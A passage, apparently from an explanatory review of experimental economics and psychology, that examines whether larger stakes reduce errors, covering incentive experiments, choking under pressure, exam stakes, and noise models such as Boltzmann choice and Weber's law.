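| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points | 35% |
| Base rates, percentages | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points | 47% |
| Base rates, numbers of people | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points | 52% |
| Card puzzle, abstract | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points | 30% |
| Card puzzle, bar | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points | 28% |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. With the large bonus, error rates still ranged from about 40% to about 90%.

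The sixth task tested anchoring, the tendency for estimates to stay close to an irrelevant number. Students first said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below an arbitrary number close to 20 or 80. They then estimated the quantity. With the large bonus, they spent 24% longer on the question, but each extra point in the arbitrary number still raised their estimates by 0.51 points, compared with 0.49 with the small bonus.

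The results surprised specialists. Enke and colleagues showed 68 forecasters, 45 of them researchers, how students had done without a bonus, and offered $100 for the best predictions of how students did with a small or large one. On average, the forecasters expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large bonus to improve it by another 25%. More than half of their predictions fell outside the 95% confidence interval around the actual result, and 90% of those were too optimistic.

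The evidence is much stronger for the two abstract tasks, where the researchers could rule out all but very small gains. For the versions with more familiar wording or numbers of people, they could not rule out gains as large as the one on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The data for the second base-rate task are compatible, though only barely, with a substantial rise from 25% to 43% correct.

The students also didn't try much harder. The large bonus added an average of 72 seconds per question, whereas the first version of the effort model predicts ten times the effort for 100 times the money. The experiment may mainly show that money buys little effort. But within the same bonus group, students who took longer did only slightly better, by about one percentage point per extra minute. This is a correlation, and weaker students may need more time, but it doesn't suggest that a few more minutes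 would have solved the problem.

Students were also quite sure of their answers, reporting average confidence of 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for both the card puzzles and the Cognitive Reflection Test. Their confidence barely rose with the bonus. Enke and colleagues suggest that students may have realised extra effort wasn't helping, or may already have felt so sure that they saw no reason to continue. In the second case, a larger bonus would only increase how much more they expected to earn from the wrong answer than from the right one.

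Changing the wording helped far more than raising the bonus. With the same small bonus, 59% of answers to the card puzzle were correct in the bar version and 19% in the abstract one. This fits Camerer and Hogarth's account, since most students know how to catch an under-age drinker but few can apply the same logic to coloured cards.

### Slower responses that are no more accurate

Enke and colleagues used time as a measure of effort, but people can slow down without deciding any better. *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases in humans* (Algermissen and den Ouden, 2024) examines an automatic tendency to act when a reward is possible and to hold back when a loss is possible. This Pavlovian bias helps when acting brings the reward, but it causes errors when a person has to hold back to get a reward or act to avoid a loss.

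The researchers analysed data from 54 people, who each completed 320 trials. Participants had to learn by trial and error whether to press a key for each of several symbols. With some symbols they could win points, and with others they could lose them. For half of the symbols, the correct response went against the bias. A red circle around the symbol meant that 50 points were at stake instead of 10.

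People responded more slowly when they saw the red circle, especially when the correct response went against the bias. But they were no more accurate, and the bias was just as strong. The researchers then fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to respond. In this model, being more careful would normally mean waiting for more evidence. But the model fitted better when the delay came from outside the decision process, for example from perceiving the symbol or carrying out the response.

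Participants received course credit and could earn only a small prize of sweets for a high score, so we can learn little from the experiment about large sums. It does show that longer response times are weak evidence of better thinking, and that applies to the extra minute or so in Nairobi too.

### Combining the evidence on pay and performance

Several meta-analyses have tested whether pay improves performance. Garbers and Konradt (2014), in *The effect of financial incentives on performance*, found a positive effect of 0.32 standard deviations across 116 studies of individual incentives. An effect of that size means the average person with an incentive does better than about 63% of people without one. The effect was smaller for less complex tasks (0.19) and larger for the quality of work than for the quantity. Both results count against the view that money mainly makes people do more simple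 work.

Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022), in *Financial Incentives and Performance*, analysed 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and found that, after correcting for publication bias, financial incentives had close to zero effect on performance in almost every setting. An imprecise estimate has to be large to be statistically significant, so if researchers and journals favour significant results, the least precise studies will report the largest effects. Cala and colleagues found this pattern and corrected for it by estimating what a perfectly precise study would show.

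Laboratory experiments were the exception, with a partial correlation of 0.07 between pay and performance (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.14). Pay would therefore account for about half a percent of the variation in performance that other factors leave unexplained. Cala and colleagues point out that none of the earlier psychology reviews had corrected for publication bias, so the figure from Garbers and Konradt may well be too high. But many of the economics studies measured school grades, blood donations or output at work, where people may fail to respond to money for reasons unrelated to errors of judgement.

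*Behavioral economics enhancers* (Yechiam, 2024) looked at reviews of biases and argued that incentives help a little. In eight studies that compared paid and unpaid people on the Cognitive Reflection Test, payment improved scores by 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was 0.19 in eleven studies of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Anchoring was also weaker in pricing studies, where the correlation between an arbitrary number and the price people gave was 0.31 without incentives and 0.16 when their choices counted in full.

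Yechiam calculates that only 17% of studies with 100 participants would detect an effect of 0.2, which could explain why Camerer and Hogarth counted so many null results. The Nairobi experiment found an effect of similar size, an improvement of about 0.20 standard deviations on the Cognitive Reflection Test. So biases do sometimes respond to money.

But most of these studies compared some pay with none, and Yechiam found that the size of the payment made little difference. If so, the benefit comes from having any reward for accuracy, which people making large decisions in everyday life already have. Incentives also did not reduce several other biases in the studies Yechiam reviewed, including the tendency to give too much weight to small probabilities. Gneezy (2026), in *Experimental methods*, similarly concludes that whether incentives increase effort and reduce noise depends on the context,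 and that complicated payment schemes can confuse people and make their answers worse.

### Higher stakes in the Allais paradox

In one well-known test, higher stakes took people further from the standard theory. Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues (2024), in *How Real is Hypothetical?*, gave 955 students in Nairobi versions of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. It consists of two choices, which are easiest to picture as draws from a bag of 100 balls. X is a sum of money:

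| | 89 balls | 10 balls | 1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | X | X | X |
| First choice, riskier option | X | 5X | 0 |
| Second choice, safer option | 0 | X | X |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0 | 5X | 0 |

Within each choice, the 89 balls pay the same whichever option the person takes. Under expected utility theory they should therefore make no difference, and the remaining 11 balls are identical in the two choices. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the safer option is better in both cases if

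0.11 × u(X) > 0.10 × u(5X)

and worse in both cases if the inequality goes the other way. Yet many people take the sure sum in the first choice and the riskier option in the second.

Each student playing for real money made only one of the two choices, so the researchers compared the share who took the safer option in the first choice with the share who took it in the second. When X was 100 shillings, the shares were 14.8% and 5.1%, a difference of 9.8 points before rounding. When X was 10,000 shillings, they were 56.0% and 31.8%, a difference of 24.1 points before rounding. Students also took longer to choose when the sums were larger, averaging 184 seconds instead of 155.

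Random noise can't explain this. The utility gap is the same in both choices, so a Boltzmann model based on expected utility predicts the same share of safer options in each. Gneezy and colleagues add that random errors push shares towards 50%. At high stakes, noise would therefore pull the 56.0% share down and the 31.8% share up, hiding part of the true difference.

More people departed from the theory when the sums were large, but the effect of certainty was no stronger when measured in odds. Few students wanted a sure 100 shillings in either choice, which left little room for a large difference in percentage points. The odds of taking the safer option were 3.2 times as high in the first choice as in the second at low stakes, and 2.7 times as high at high stakes.

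These departures from expected utility may not be errors. A person who gives up a sure month's income and then draws the one losing ball has good reason for regret. In the second choice, most draws pay nothing anyway, so losing is less painful. If people care about avoiding that regret, their choices may serve them well. A defender of expected utility would reply that the 89 balls should not affect the choice, because they pay the same under both options. Gneezy and colleagues say the problem has no objectively right answer. Their results therefore count against the claim that large payoffs bring people into line with expected utility, but they are much weaker evidence of more mistakes than the mammography problem is.

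Other students made both choices for imaginary money. They also took longer when the sums were larger (176 seconds instead of 153), and the difference in safer choices rose from 16.9 to 30.8 points. People evidently think for longer about a large sum even when they can't win it, so taking extra time need not be a deliberate attempt to get a better result.

### Learning, advice and markets

Many economists would object that a student who answers two unfamiliar questions alone is a poor guide to large decisions elsewhere. People can practise, take a class or ask an expert, and they have more reason to do so when more is at stake. Camerer and Hogarth accept much of this. They write that experiments hold people's skills almost fixed and may therefore understate the effect of incentives over a longer period.

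Practice can reduce errors more than higher pay does. In Smith and Walker's first-price auctions, one session of experience reduced the scatter of bids about as much as multiplying the payoffs by ten or twenty. But what people learn may not carry over to a slightly different problem. Kagel and Levin showed this in auctions for an object worth the same unknown amount to every bidder. The highest bidder has usually overestimated that amount, a problem known as the winner's curse. Bidders with two rivals gradually learned to bid less. When they faced five rivals, they raised their bids, although they should have lowered them again because the highest estimate is likely to be even further off with more bidders.

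Advice could help even someone who makes a decision only once. A woman with a positive mammogram doesn't have to work out the probability of cancer herself. But she has to suspect that she needs help, and the Nairobi students were confident in answers that were mostly wrong. If higher stakes don't lower that confidence, they may not prompt people to seek advice. None of these experiments let people buy advice, so they didn't test whether higher stakes make people more likely to seek it.

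Markets can correct errors through repetition and the prices other people offer. Camerer and Hogarth counted four experiments on simple trading markets, and higher pay improved results in three of them. However, in 1987 Camerer tested whether a bias in judging probabilities affected the prices of risky assets. Paying about five times as much per asset made no consistent difference to the bias.

Cox and Grether studied preference reversals, in which people choose the safer of two gambles but then put a higher price on the riskier one. In their experiment, people set their prices in repeated auctions where the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. Among those playing for money, repeated feedback from the auction cut the rate of these reversals from about 75% in the first round to under 30% by the fifth. Doubling the pay made almost no difference in either round.

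## The case that very high stakes make people perform worse

Doubling the pay neither helped nor hurt Cox and Grether's participants. But some psychologists and economists think that high enough stakes can make people perform worse than they usually do, which they call choking under pressure. A familiar example from sport is a kicker who misses an easy kick in the last minute of a match. If people also choke when they make decisions, errors could become more common in the choices where they matter most.

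### Worry, self-monitoring and arousal

Yu (2015), in *Choking under pressure*, reviews three explanations. One is that worry takes up working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Someone multiplying 17 by 24 in their head has to remember partial results, and thinking about what will happen if they fail leaves less room for them. Worry should therefore do the most harm in tasks such as mental arithmetic, and to people with a large working memory, because their usual methods rely on it. Yu cites studies that found this pattern.

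Another explanation is that people pay too much attention to what they are doing. Beginners follow a skill step by step, but with practice the steps become automatic. Baumeister proposed in 1984 that pressure makes people watch their own movements again, which disrupts the automatic steps. If so, pressure should hurt practised people more than beginners, and a distraction should help them. Beilock and colleagues found that expert golfers putted better when they had a second task to think about, or when the instructions stressed speed. Beilock and Carr reduced choking under pressure by training people in situations that made them self-conscious.

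The third explanation is arousal, the state of alertness that comes with a faster heartbeat. In 1908, Yerkes and Dodson used electric shocks to teach rodents which areas of a cage were safe, and the animals learned fastest when the shocks were moderate. Psychologists generalised this into an upside-down U curve, in which performance improves with arousal up to a point and then declines. Performance peaks at a lower level of arousal on difficult tasks, so the same prize might help someone cycle faster but make them worse at algebra. High arousal also narrows attention, which could be why cash prizes slowed people down in Glucksberg's puzzle.

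The arousal explanation is hard to refute. Researchers seldom know in advance what level of arousal produces the best performance, so they can explain an improvement by saying that arousal was too low before, and a decline by saying that it became too high. Yu adds that the way high arousal harms performance is relatively unclear. The other two explanations lead to more specific predictions: a distraction should hurt people who are short of working memory and help people who are watching themselves too closely.

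### Large prizes for games and puzzles

*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known experiments with very large rewards. In the experiment described in the 2005 version of the paper, 87 residents of a rural town in India each played six games. The top prize in each game was 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. The largest prize, 400 rupees (about $8), was not far below what the average person in rural India spent in a month. Players won the full prize for a "very good" result, half for a "good" one and nothing otherwise.

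| Game | What players had to do | Share of possible winnings, 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing Quarters | Fit nine metal pieces into a frame | 27% | 38% | 5% |
| Simon | Repeat a sequence of coloured lights | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| Digit recall | Recall the last three digits of a list that stops without warning | 54% | 55% | 40% |
| Labyrinth | Tilt a board to steer a ball past holes | 43% | 27% | 16% |
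| Dart Ball | Throw tennis balls at a target | 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Roll-Up | Drop a ball into a far slot by moving two rods | 23% | 22% | 10% |
| All six games | | 35% | 37% | 20% |

Raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees made little difference overall, but raising it to 400 almost halved the share of the prize that people won. Ariely and colleagues had expected performance to fall less in concentration games such as digit recall, but found no clear difference between types of game. When they compared the largest prize with the two smaller ones combined, the decline was statistically significant for Packing Quarters, Simon and Labyrinth, but not for the other three games.

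The scoring also exaggerates some of the differences. In digit recall, players averaged 4.9 correct answers out of 14 with the smallest prize and 4.6 with the largest. But the share who reached the six needed for the full prize fell from 43% to 21%.

Ariely and colleagues then tested 24 students at MIT, who could earn up to $30 or up to $300 for four minutes' work. When the reward was larger, students did worse at finding the two numbers in a grid that added up to 10, but better at pressing two keys alternately as many times as possible. This makes sense if large rewards reliably increase effort but impair thinking. In Chicago, 39 students tried to solve three anagrams a minute, for 33 cents each. They solved 1.16 on average when they worked privately and 0.67 when the others watched. That is a large effect, but the experiment tested the effect of an audience rather than the size of a payoff.

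The Indian experiment had about 29 people at each prize level, too few to settle the question, and no other team seems to have published a direct replication. The nearest comparison is Enke and colleagues' experiment in Nairobi, which shares an author with the Indian one and offered students a similar reward relative to their income. Performance did not decline significantly on any of its tasks. However, the Nairobi students were very different from the participants in India, who had an average of 5.6 years of schooling. The tasks also differed, which may matter more.

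### Rewards that are large for the situation

Other researchers have found choking with far smaller sums. Mobbs, Hassabis and colleagues (2009), in *Choking on the Money*, had 14 people in a brain scanner chase computer-controlled prey around a maze. People caught 74% of the prey worth 50 pence but only 64% of those worth £5. With £5 at stake, they also more often got close to the prey and then missed a turn (22% of chases, compared with 14% for 50 pence).

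Few people would call £5 a very high stake. If £5 can make people perform worse when a month's income did not in Nairobi, the effect can't depend on the absolute amount. People may be responding to how unusual a reward is.

In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios*, Smoulder, Pavlovsky and colleagues (2021) trained three rhesus monkeys to reach quickly for a target and hold still on it. A symbol showed the monkey in advance whether the reward would be small, medium, large or a "jackpot" ten times the size of the medium one. Jackpots came up in 5% of trials. The monkeys' success rates rose by 8 to 25 percentage points between small and large rewards, then fell by 10 to 25 points for the jackpot. One of the monkeys still did worse on jackpot trials after nearly a month of practice with them.

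The researchers then varied the size and rarity of the reward separately for one monkey. Compared with the ordinary large reward, a reward of the same size that was as rare as the jackpot lowered the monkey's success rate by about 4 percentage points. A jackpot-sized reward that came up as often as the others lowered it by about the same amount. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the jackpot itself, which was both rare and big, lowered success by more than 14 points. Although this result comes from a single animal, it suggests that people who regularly handle large sums may not choke over them.

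People can also feel pressure when no money is involved. Yamada, Miyata and Kudo (2025), in *An experimental paradigm to manipulate physiological arousal using consecutive successes*, asked 15 people to press a sensor with a precise amount of force, aiming to succeed ten times in a row. About half of the attempts succeeded. At a success rate of exactly one half, getting ten in a row takes 2,046 attempts on average. Compared with a success, a failure on the first attempt of a streak then adds an average of 2 attempts to the total, while a failure on the tenth adds 2,046. The stakes therefore grow about a thousandfold over a streak, although the task stays the same.

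Heart rates rose by up to 20 beats a minute during long streaks, far more than in most experiments on pressure. But people became more accurate as their streaks grew, with no sign of a downturn. Among 15 others whose goal was 100 successes in any order, neither heart rate nor accuracy changed during a streak. The extra accuracy therefore seems to have come from having consecutive successes as the goal, not from succeeding several times in a row.

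Yamada, Tsutsui and Kudo (2026), in *Fragile streak goals elicit multimodal pressure responses and late-stage performance decline*, found a different pattern when people had to hold a cursor inside a target. The 22 people who needed ten successes in a row improved as they neared their longest streak, then got worse when they reached it. Another 22 who could collect their successes in any order showed no reliable decline. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because a person's longest streak normally ends with a failure, but this is also true of the comparison group, whose decline was smaller. It is unclear why this task produced an upside-down U and the team's 2025 task did not. In 2025, Yamada and colleagues suggested that their task was too easy.

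### What brain recordings add

In the maze experiment, people whose midbrain responded more strongly as they closed in on the £5 prey also lost more accuracy. The midbrain helps produce the drive to pursue rewards, so Mobbs and colleagues concluded that too much motivation had caused the errors.

Chib, De Martino and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Paradoxical Performance for Monetary Incentives*, proposed that people choke because they are afraid of losing. After a day of practice, 18 people moved a virtual weight on a spring to a target for prizes between $0 and $100. On hard trials, performance improved as the prize grew, then worsened as it grew further. On easy trials, the prize had no significant effect. When people first saw the prize, activity in the ventral striatum, a brain area that responds to rewards, rose with the prize's size. The activity then fell while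 they were moving the weight, and fell further for larger prizes. Other researchers had seen a similar fall when people faced a possible loss.

Chib and colleagues inferred that people treat the prize as already theirs and then worry about losing it. To check this, they used separate gambles to measure how much more weight each of 32 people gave to losses than to gains. People who gave losses more weight tended to choke more on hard trials (a correlation of 0.53).

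The link between choking and dislike of losses has not been replicated consistently. Yu cites one successful replication, but also a study by Lee and Grafton that found no such link and found that choking was more common in impulsive people. *Reappraisal of incentives ameliorates choking under pressure*, a later imaging study, also found no significant link.

Brain scans are also of limited help in separating the three explanations, because specialists disagree about what to look for. Yu expects worry to reduce activity in the areas that control attention, whereas Mobbs and colleagues expected it to increase activity in working-memory systems, so the same scan could count for or against the explanation based on worry.

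Recordings from single neurons are more precise. Pecchia, in *A Novel Neural Explanation for Choking Under Pressure*, describes a 2024 study in which Smoulder and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons in the monkeys' motor cortex. Before a good reach, activity there tends to settle into a particular pattern. Larger rewards brought the activity closer to this pattern, but very large jackpot rewards moved it away, and the signals then carried less information about the coming movement. This shows that jackpots interfere with preparing a movement, not only with correcting it at the end. Christopher Mesagno, who studies anxiety in sport, told Live Science (*Monkey study reveals science behind 'choking under pressure'*) that human choking can involve a social anxiety that monkeys may not have.

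### Exams that count and exams that don't

Exams are closer to everyday decisions, since people have to work out which answer is right, and much can depend on the result. In *Differential performance in high vs. low stakes tests*, Schlosser, Neeman and Attali (2019) studied people who had just taken the GRE, a test that many American graduate schools require. More than 8,000 of them volunteered for an extra section that had the same time limit but did not count towards their score.

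Both men and women did worse on the extra section, which didn't count, and men's scores dropped more. Men led women by 0.55 standard deviations on the real mathematics section and by 0.30 on the extra one. This was partly because men put less effort into the extra section, and Schlosser and colleagues found no evidence that test anxiety played a role. The extra section always came last, so tiredness may explain some of the drop in both groups' scores, but the results still fit the effort model better than choking.

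Other studies find that women do worse relative to men when an exam matters more. Azmat, Calsamiglia and Iriberri (2014), in *Gender Differences in Response to Big Stakes*, looked at high-school tests that counted for between 5% and 27% of the final grade. Girls did better than boys, but their lead was smaller in the tests that counted for more and disappeared in the exams that made up half of the university entry grade. Schlosser and colleagues describe this as girls doing worse and boys doing better. In China, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2014), in *Gender Gap under Pressure*, compared the national university entrance exam with a mock exam two months earlier. The gap between men and women was 0.15 standard deviations larger in the real exam.

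A performance gap between two groups can widen because one improves more than the other, so a wider gap does not show that anyone performed worse under pressure. Bonneau and Dousset (2026) studied students preparing for the entrance exams of elite French science schools and found that the gender gap grew in more competitive classes mainly because men gained more, not because women underperformed. Important exams also tend to differ from minor ones in format and timing, so a difference in results between them may not be due to the stakes.

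The cleanest comparisons come from reforms that changed how much an existing test counted. When a reform in Spain gave the university entrance exam more weight, women's scores fell, especially among the best students, according to a study by Arenas and Calsamiglia cited in Loviglio, Rattini and Stronati's *Do High-Stakes Exams Widen Gender Gaps in Early Adolescence?* This is some of the better evidence that higher stakes can hurt people in a task that depends on thinking. *Do High-Stakes Exams Widen Gender Gaps in Early Adolescence?* itself studies younger students in Italy, where a national test taken at age 13 or 14 stopped counting towards the final school grade. Girls did slightly better relative to boys while the test still counted, by 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations.

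### Carrying out an action or choosing one

The Boltzmann model describes which option a person picks, not how well they carry it out. If a golfer picks the right line and then pushes the ball wide, the model does not predict the miss. Much of the evidence for choking concerns this kind of error, in reaching, steering, throwing and pressing with the right force.

In the 2021 study, the monkeys that failed so often on jackpot trials also chose between two targets with different rewards in a separate task. They chose the jackpot every time it was on offer and the larger reward more than 95% of the time overall, so they clearly knew which reward they wanted. But these choices were easy because the rewards differed so much. To find out whether high stakes harm choice itself, researchers would have to offer two options that are hard to tell apart and vary the stakes.

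In *Endogenous cortisol correlates with performance under pressure on a working memory task*, 20 capuchin monkeys saw a picture and then had to pick the same one from a set. On a quarter of the trials, a blue background meant that a correct answer earned three rewards instead of one. The monkeys had learned to associate blue with harder trials, but these trials were no harder than the rest. According to *Under pressure*, a review of high-stakes decisions in humans and other animals, many of the capuchins did not perform worse under pressure, and some did better.

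The line between action and choice is not always clear. On jackpot trials, the rhesus monkeys slowed down as they approached the target and often ran out of time before they reached it, which was a poor decision about how fast to move. Each turn in the maze was also a quick choice between two paths. And if worry uses up working memory, it should affect any decision that requires calculation, such as comparing two mortgages. The adding task at MIT is direct evidence of this, but it had only 24 participants.

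In the two experiments closest to the question, higher stakes did not make people perform worse. Esteban-Casanelles and Gonçalves's players chose better when the prizes were larger, and the Nairobi students reasoned about as well for a month's income as for a dollar. Most of the tasks in which people choked also gave them only seconds or minutes. Unlike someone in an emergency, a person choosing a pension can calm down and check the figures the next day. Choking is well established for skilled movements and plausible for hard thinking under time pressure, but there is little evidence of it in decisions that people can make slowly.

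### Errors that fall and then rise

When choking occurs, a Boltzmann model with a fixed β cannot describe it, because errors in that model become rarer as the payoff gap widens. For errors to become more common, β has to shrink by a larger factor than the payoffs grow. If payoffs increase tenfold, for example, β must fall to less than a tenth of its original value.

We can roughly estimate the size of the change from the maze experiment by treating each chase as a choice between success and failure. The odds of success were about 2.9 to 1 for 50 pence and 1.8 to 1 for £5. In the Boltzmann formula, the logarithm of these odds equals β times the prize, so β was about 2.1 per pound for the small prize and 0.11 for the large one, or about a nineteenth as large. People's average loss from failure rose from 13 pence a chase to £1.81, a fourteenfold increase, although the prize was only ten times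 as large.

Curved utility cannot explain this fall in performance, although it could explain a constant error rate. A failed chase paid nothing, so the difference in utility between success and failure was the full utility of the prize, and £5 is worth more than 50 pence under any utility function that increases with money. A real fall in performance is therefore stronger evidence against a fixed β than constant performance would be.

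How to fix the model depends on why people choke. Too much arousal might make every judgement noisier, which means a lower β. Worry might instead cause more lapses. If the payoff gap is so wide that ordinary noise hardly matters, and higher stakes raise the lapse rate from 10% to 20%, the error rate doubles from 5% to 10% without any change in β.

The monkeys' errors look more like a bias than random noise. They tended to overshoot the target when the reward was small and to stop short of it when the reward was a jackpot. Adding more random noise to the model would not reproduce this pattern, because the errors at each of these reward sizes went mostly in one direction.

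An experiment with only two levels of reward can miss a rise and fall in performance. In a study by Smoulder and colleagues, one monkey's success rate rose by 8.1 points between small and large rewards, then fell by 9.6 points for the jackpot. If they had compared only the small reward with the jackpot, they would have found almost no effect of stakes on that animal.

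## The case that errors depend on relative differences, not on the amount at stake

The explanations based on choking, effort and the Boltzmann model all imply that accuracy depends on how much a person stands to gain or lose. Some economists and psychologists think this amount matters much less than the relative difference between the options. A $2 difference in price, for example, is easier to notice between two lunches than between two cars. If they are right, people may make errors about as often in large decisions as in small ones, and lose far more from each error in the large ones.

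### Noise that grows with the amount

The idea comes from research on perception. When people judge at a glance which of two clouds has more dots, their accuracy depends on the ratio of the two numbers, not the difference between them. Psychologists call this Weber's law, and it holds for many other kinds of perception.

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, set out a simple model of it. The mind represents a number as its logarithm plus random noise, and the noise has the same standard deviation, ν, for every number. A constant error in the logarithm is a constant percentage error in the number itself, so the impression of 100 is ten times as noisy as the impression of 10. The person picks whichever number gives the larger impression. The difference between the two impressions follows a normal distribution with mean ln(n₂/n₁) and variance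 2ν², so

P(picking the larger number) = Φ( ln(n₂/n₁) / (√2 × ν) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Suppose someone glances at two piles of dollar coins, one of 10 and one of 12, and takes the pile that looks larger. If ν is 0.15, they take the wrong one about 20% of the time. The error rate is the same for piles of 100 and 120, because only the ratio appears in the formula, but each error loses $20 instead of $2. The average loss per choice therefore rises from 39 cents to $3.90. Under the Boltzmann model with a fixed β, someone with the same error rate on the small piles would choose wrongly between the large piles only about once in 1.4 million choices.

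Logarithmic utility would produce the same error rates, but it would also mean that losing $20 at the larger scale matters no more to the person than losing $2 at the smaller one. If the errors instead come from noisy perception, the person may care ten times as much about the $20 and still lose it just as often.

People can count coins and read price tags, so Khaw and colleagues do not expect anyone to take $20 over $22 when both sums are certain and in plain view. But they cite evidence that reading a number also gives people a rough sense of its size, which people may use when exact arithmetic is too much trouble. For example, Dehaene and Marques asked people to estimate the prices of products, and the scatter of the estimates grew in proportion to the price.

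### Gambles as rough estimates

Choosing between a sure sum and a gamble usually takes some arithmetic, so Khaw and colleagues applied their model there. A person can take a sum C or a gamble that pays X with probability p and otherwise nothing. They have a noisy impression of each amount and some idea of which amounts are typical. Since the impressions are unreliable, the best estimate of each amount lies somewhere between the impression and a typical amount. If the impression of ln X rises by 1, the logarithm of the estimate rises only by a fraction w, which is smaller the noisier the impressions are. The person gambles when p times the estimate of X is larger than the estimate of C, which happens with probability

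P(gamble) = Φ( [ln(X/C) − (1/w) × ln(1/p)] / (√2 × ν) )

X and C appear only as a ratio, so multiplying both by ten should leave the choices unchanged. The formula also produces caution in someone who cares only about average earnings. Because w is less than one, the person takes an even chance of a prize half the time only when the prize is more than twice the sure sum. Khaw and colleagues fitted the model to a participant in a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who could pay 5 cents for an even chance of a prize. A 10-cent prize would have made the bet fair, but this person needed about 10.7 cents to accept it half the time. In the model, the person needs the same extra 7% on any bet that is small compared with their wealth.

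To test this, the researchers gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each between a sure sum, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a prize up to four times as large. The share of people who gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure sum. A model with a single curve for all the sums outperformed one with a separate curve for each, after a penalty for the extra parameters. The single-curve model also fitted much better than logit and probit models with curved utility and constant noise. It fitted worst at $31.40, where people responded less to the size of the prize than it predicted.

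This is good evidence against constant noise for sums of this size, but the sure sums differed by less than a factor of six. Holt and Laury, who offered real prizes of hundreds of dollars, found that people became more cautious as the payoffs grew. Khaw and colleagues reply that ordinary risk aversion may add to the effect of noise when the sums are large enough to matter to someone's wealth.

People may turn down a favourable gamble in error or because they dislike risk. Two studies support the first explanation. Khaw and colleagues found that students whose choices were more random were also more cautious. Garcia and colleagues replicated this and found that people who compared clouds of dots less precisely also chose more randomly and more cautiously with gambles. A dislike of risk alone gives no reason to expect either pattern.

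In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), the same economists asked people how much they would pay for a gamble. The logarithm of the bid rose linearly with the logarithm of the prize. If the slope is 0.9, for example, a prize ten times as large raises the bid only about eightfold, so people undervalue large prizes more than small ones. Stakes can therefore change the bias in people's valuations even when the noise stays proportional. The model implies a stronger effect when people name a price than when they choose between two options.

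### Options that are hard to compare

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, locate the difficulty elsewhere. In their model, people have trouble weighing advantages against disadvantages, so a choice is easy when one option is better in every respect and hard when each option is much better in some respects and much worse in others. They measure this with the ratio

(difference in total value) / (sum of the differences on each feature, ignoring their signs)

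where every difference is in units of value, such as dollars. The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good on every feature, and near 0 when large advantages almost cancel out.

For example, suppose plan A charges a customer a flat fee of $30 and $10 for data, $40 in all. Each of these alternatives costs $3 more:

| Alternative to plan A | Flat fee | Data charge | Sum of separate differences | Ratio |
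|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B | $31 | $12 | $3 | 1 |
| Plan C | $28 | $15 | $7 | 0.43 |
| Plan D | $10 | $33 | $43 | 0.07 |

The Boltzmann model predicts the same error rate for all three, because the payoff gap is the same. Shubatt and Yang predict the fewest errors with plan B and the most with plan D. Multiplying every charge by ten raises the cost of each error to $30 but doesn't change the ratios, so Shubatt and Yang predict the same error rates as before.

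Shubatt and Yang tested this with phone plans that had two to four kinds of charge. Participants chose for a customer whose data use they knew, so every problem had a right answer, and they could earn whatever money they saved the customer. Across 662 problems, a straight line fitted to the results falls from an error rate of 32% at a ratio of 0 to 6% at a ratio of 1. Participants took about 20 seconds to choose at the low end and 12 at the high end. When Shubatt and Yang controlled for the exact difference in cost, the effect of the ratio on errors did not change, and the difference in cost added almost nothing. A logit model based only on the difference in cost explained 0.1% of the variation in choices between problems, compared with 36% for their own model.

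The standard model fails badly here, in a task where it is clear what counts as an error. But the better plan saved only $4.78 more on average, and each participant had a one-in-two chance of a bonus based on one of 50 choices, so a mistake cost them about 5 cents on average. They had little reason to concentrate harder on the problems with larger savings.

The ratio also predicted errors in choices between gambles. In one dataset, people were told to pick the gamble with the higher average payoff, and errors fell from about 40% at the lowest ratios to 9% at the highest. The size of the payoff difference had a small effect of its own. Shubatt and Yang treat the ease of each comparison as fixed, so people in their model can't work harder on a comparison when more depends on it. This simplification is part of the reason the model predicts that stakes make no difference.

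### Values learned within a context

People learn the value of many things by trying them, and they may remember how good an option was compared with the alternatives instead of what it paid. Under range adaptation, a learner stores each outcome as

(outcome − lowest outcome in the context) / (highest outcome − lowest outcome)

so the best result in any context counts as 1 and the worst as 0. Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, argue that people do this, and that it helps them learn but leaves them with irrational preferences.

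In a hypothetical pair of buttons, the first pays 10 cents on 75% of presses and the second pays 10 cents on 25%. A second pair has the same chances but pays $1. With β at 5 per dollar, someone who has learned the true averages errs 44% of the time in the 10-cent pair, where the averages differ by 5 cents, and 8% of the time in the $1 pair, where they differ by 50 cents. A range-adapting learner gives the buttons in each pair values of 0.75 and 0.25. With β at 5 on this new scale, they err 8% of the time in both pairs. Range adaptation makes errors equally common at both stakes here because it lowers the error rate in the 10-cent pair and leaves the rate in the $1 pair unchanged.

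Problems arise when an option appears outside its original context. The better 10-cent button pays 7.5 cents on average and the worse $1 button pays 25 cents, but the learner remembers their values as 0.75 and 0.25. Given a choice between the two, the learner therefore picks the 10-cent button 92% of the time, even though it pays less than a third as much.

Such choices have another possible explanation besides range adaptation. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* proposes that people also reward themselves internally for doing well in the current context. In one of the data sets it examines, this model accounted for about 50% of participants and range adaptation for 39%. A fixed β per dollar would require people to learn unadjusted values, but a model that learned this way accounted for only 1% of participants.

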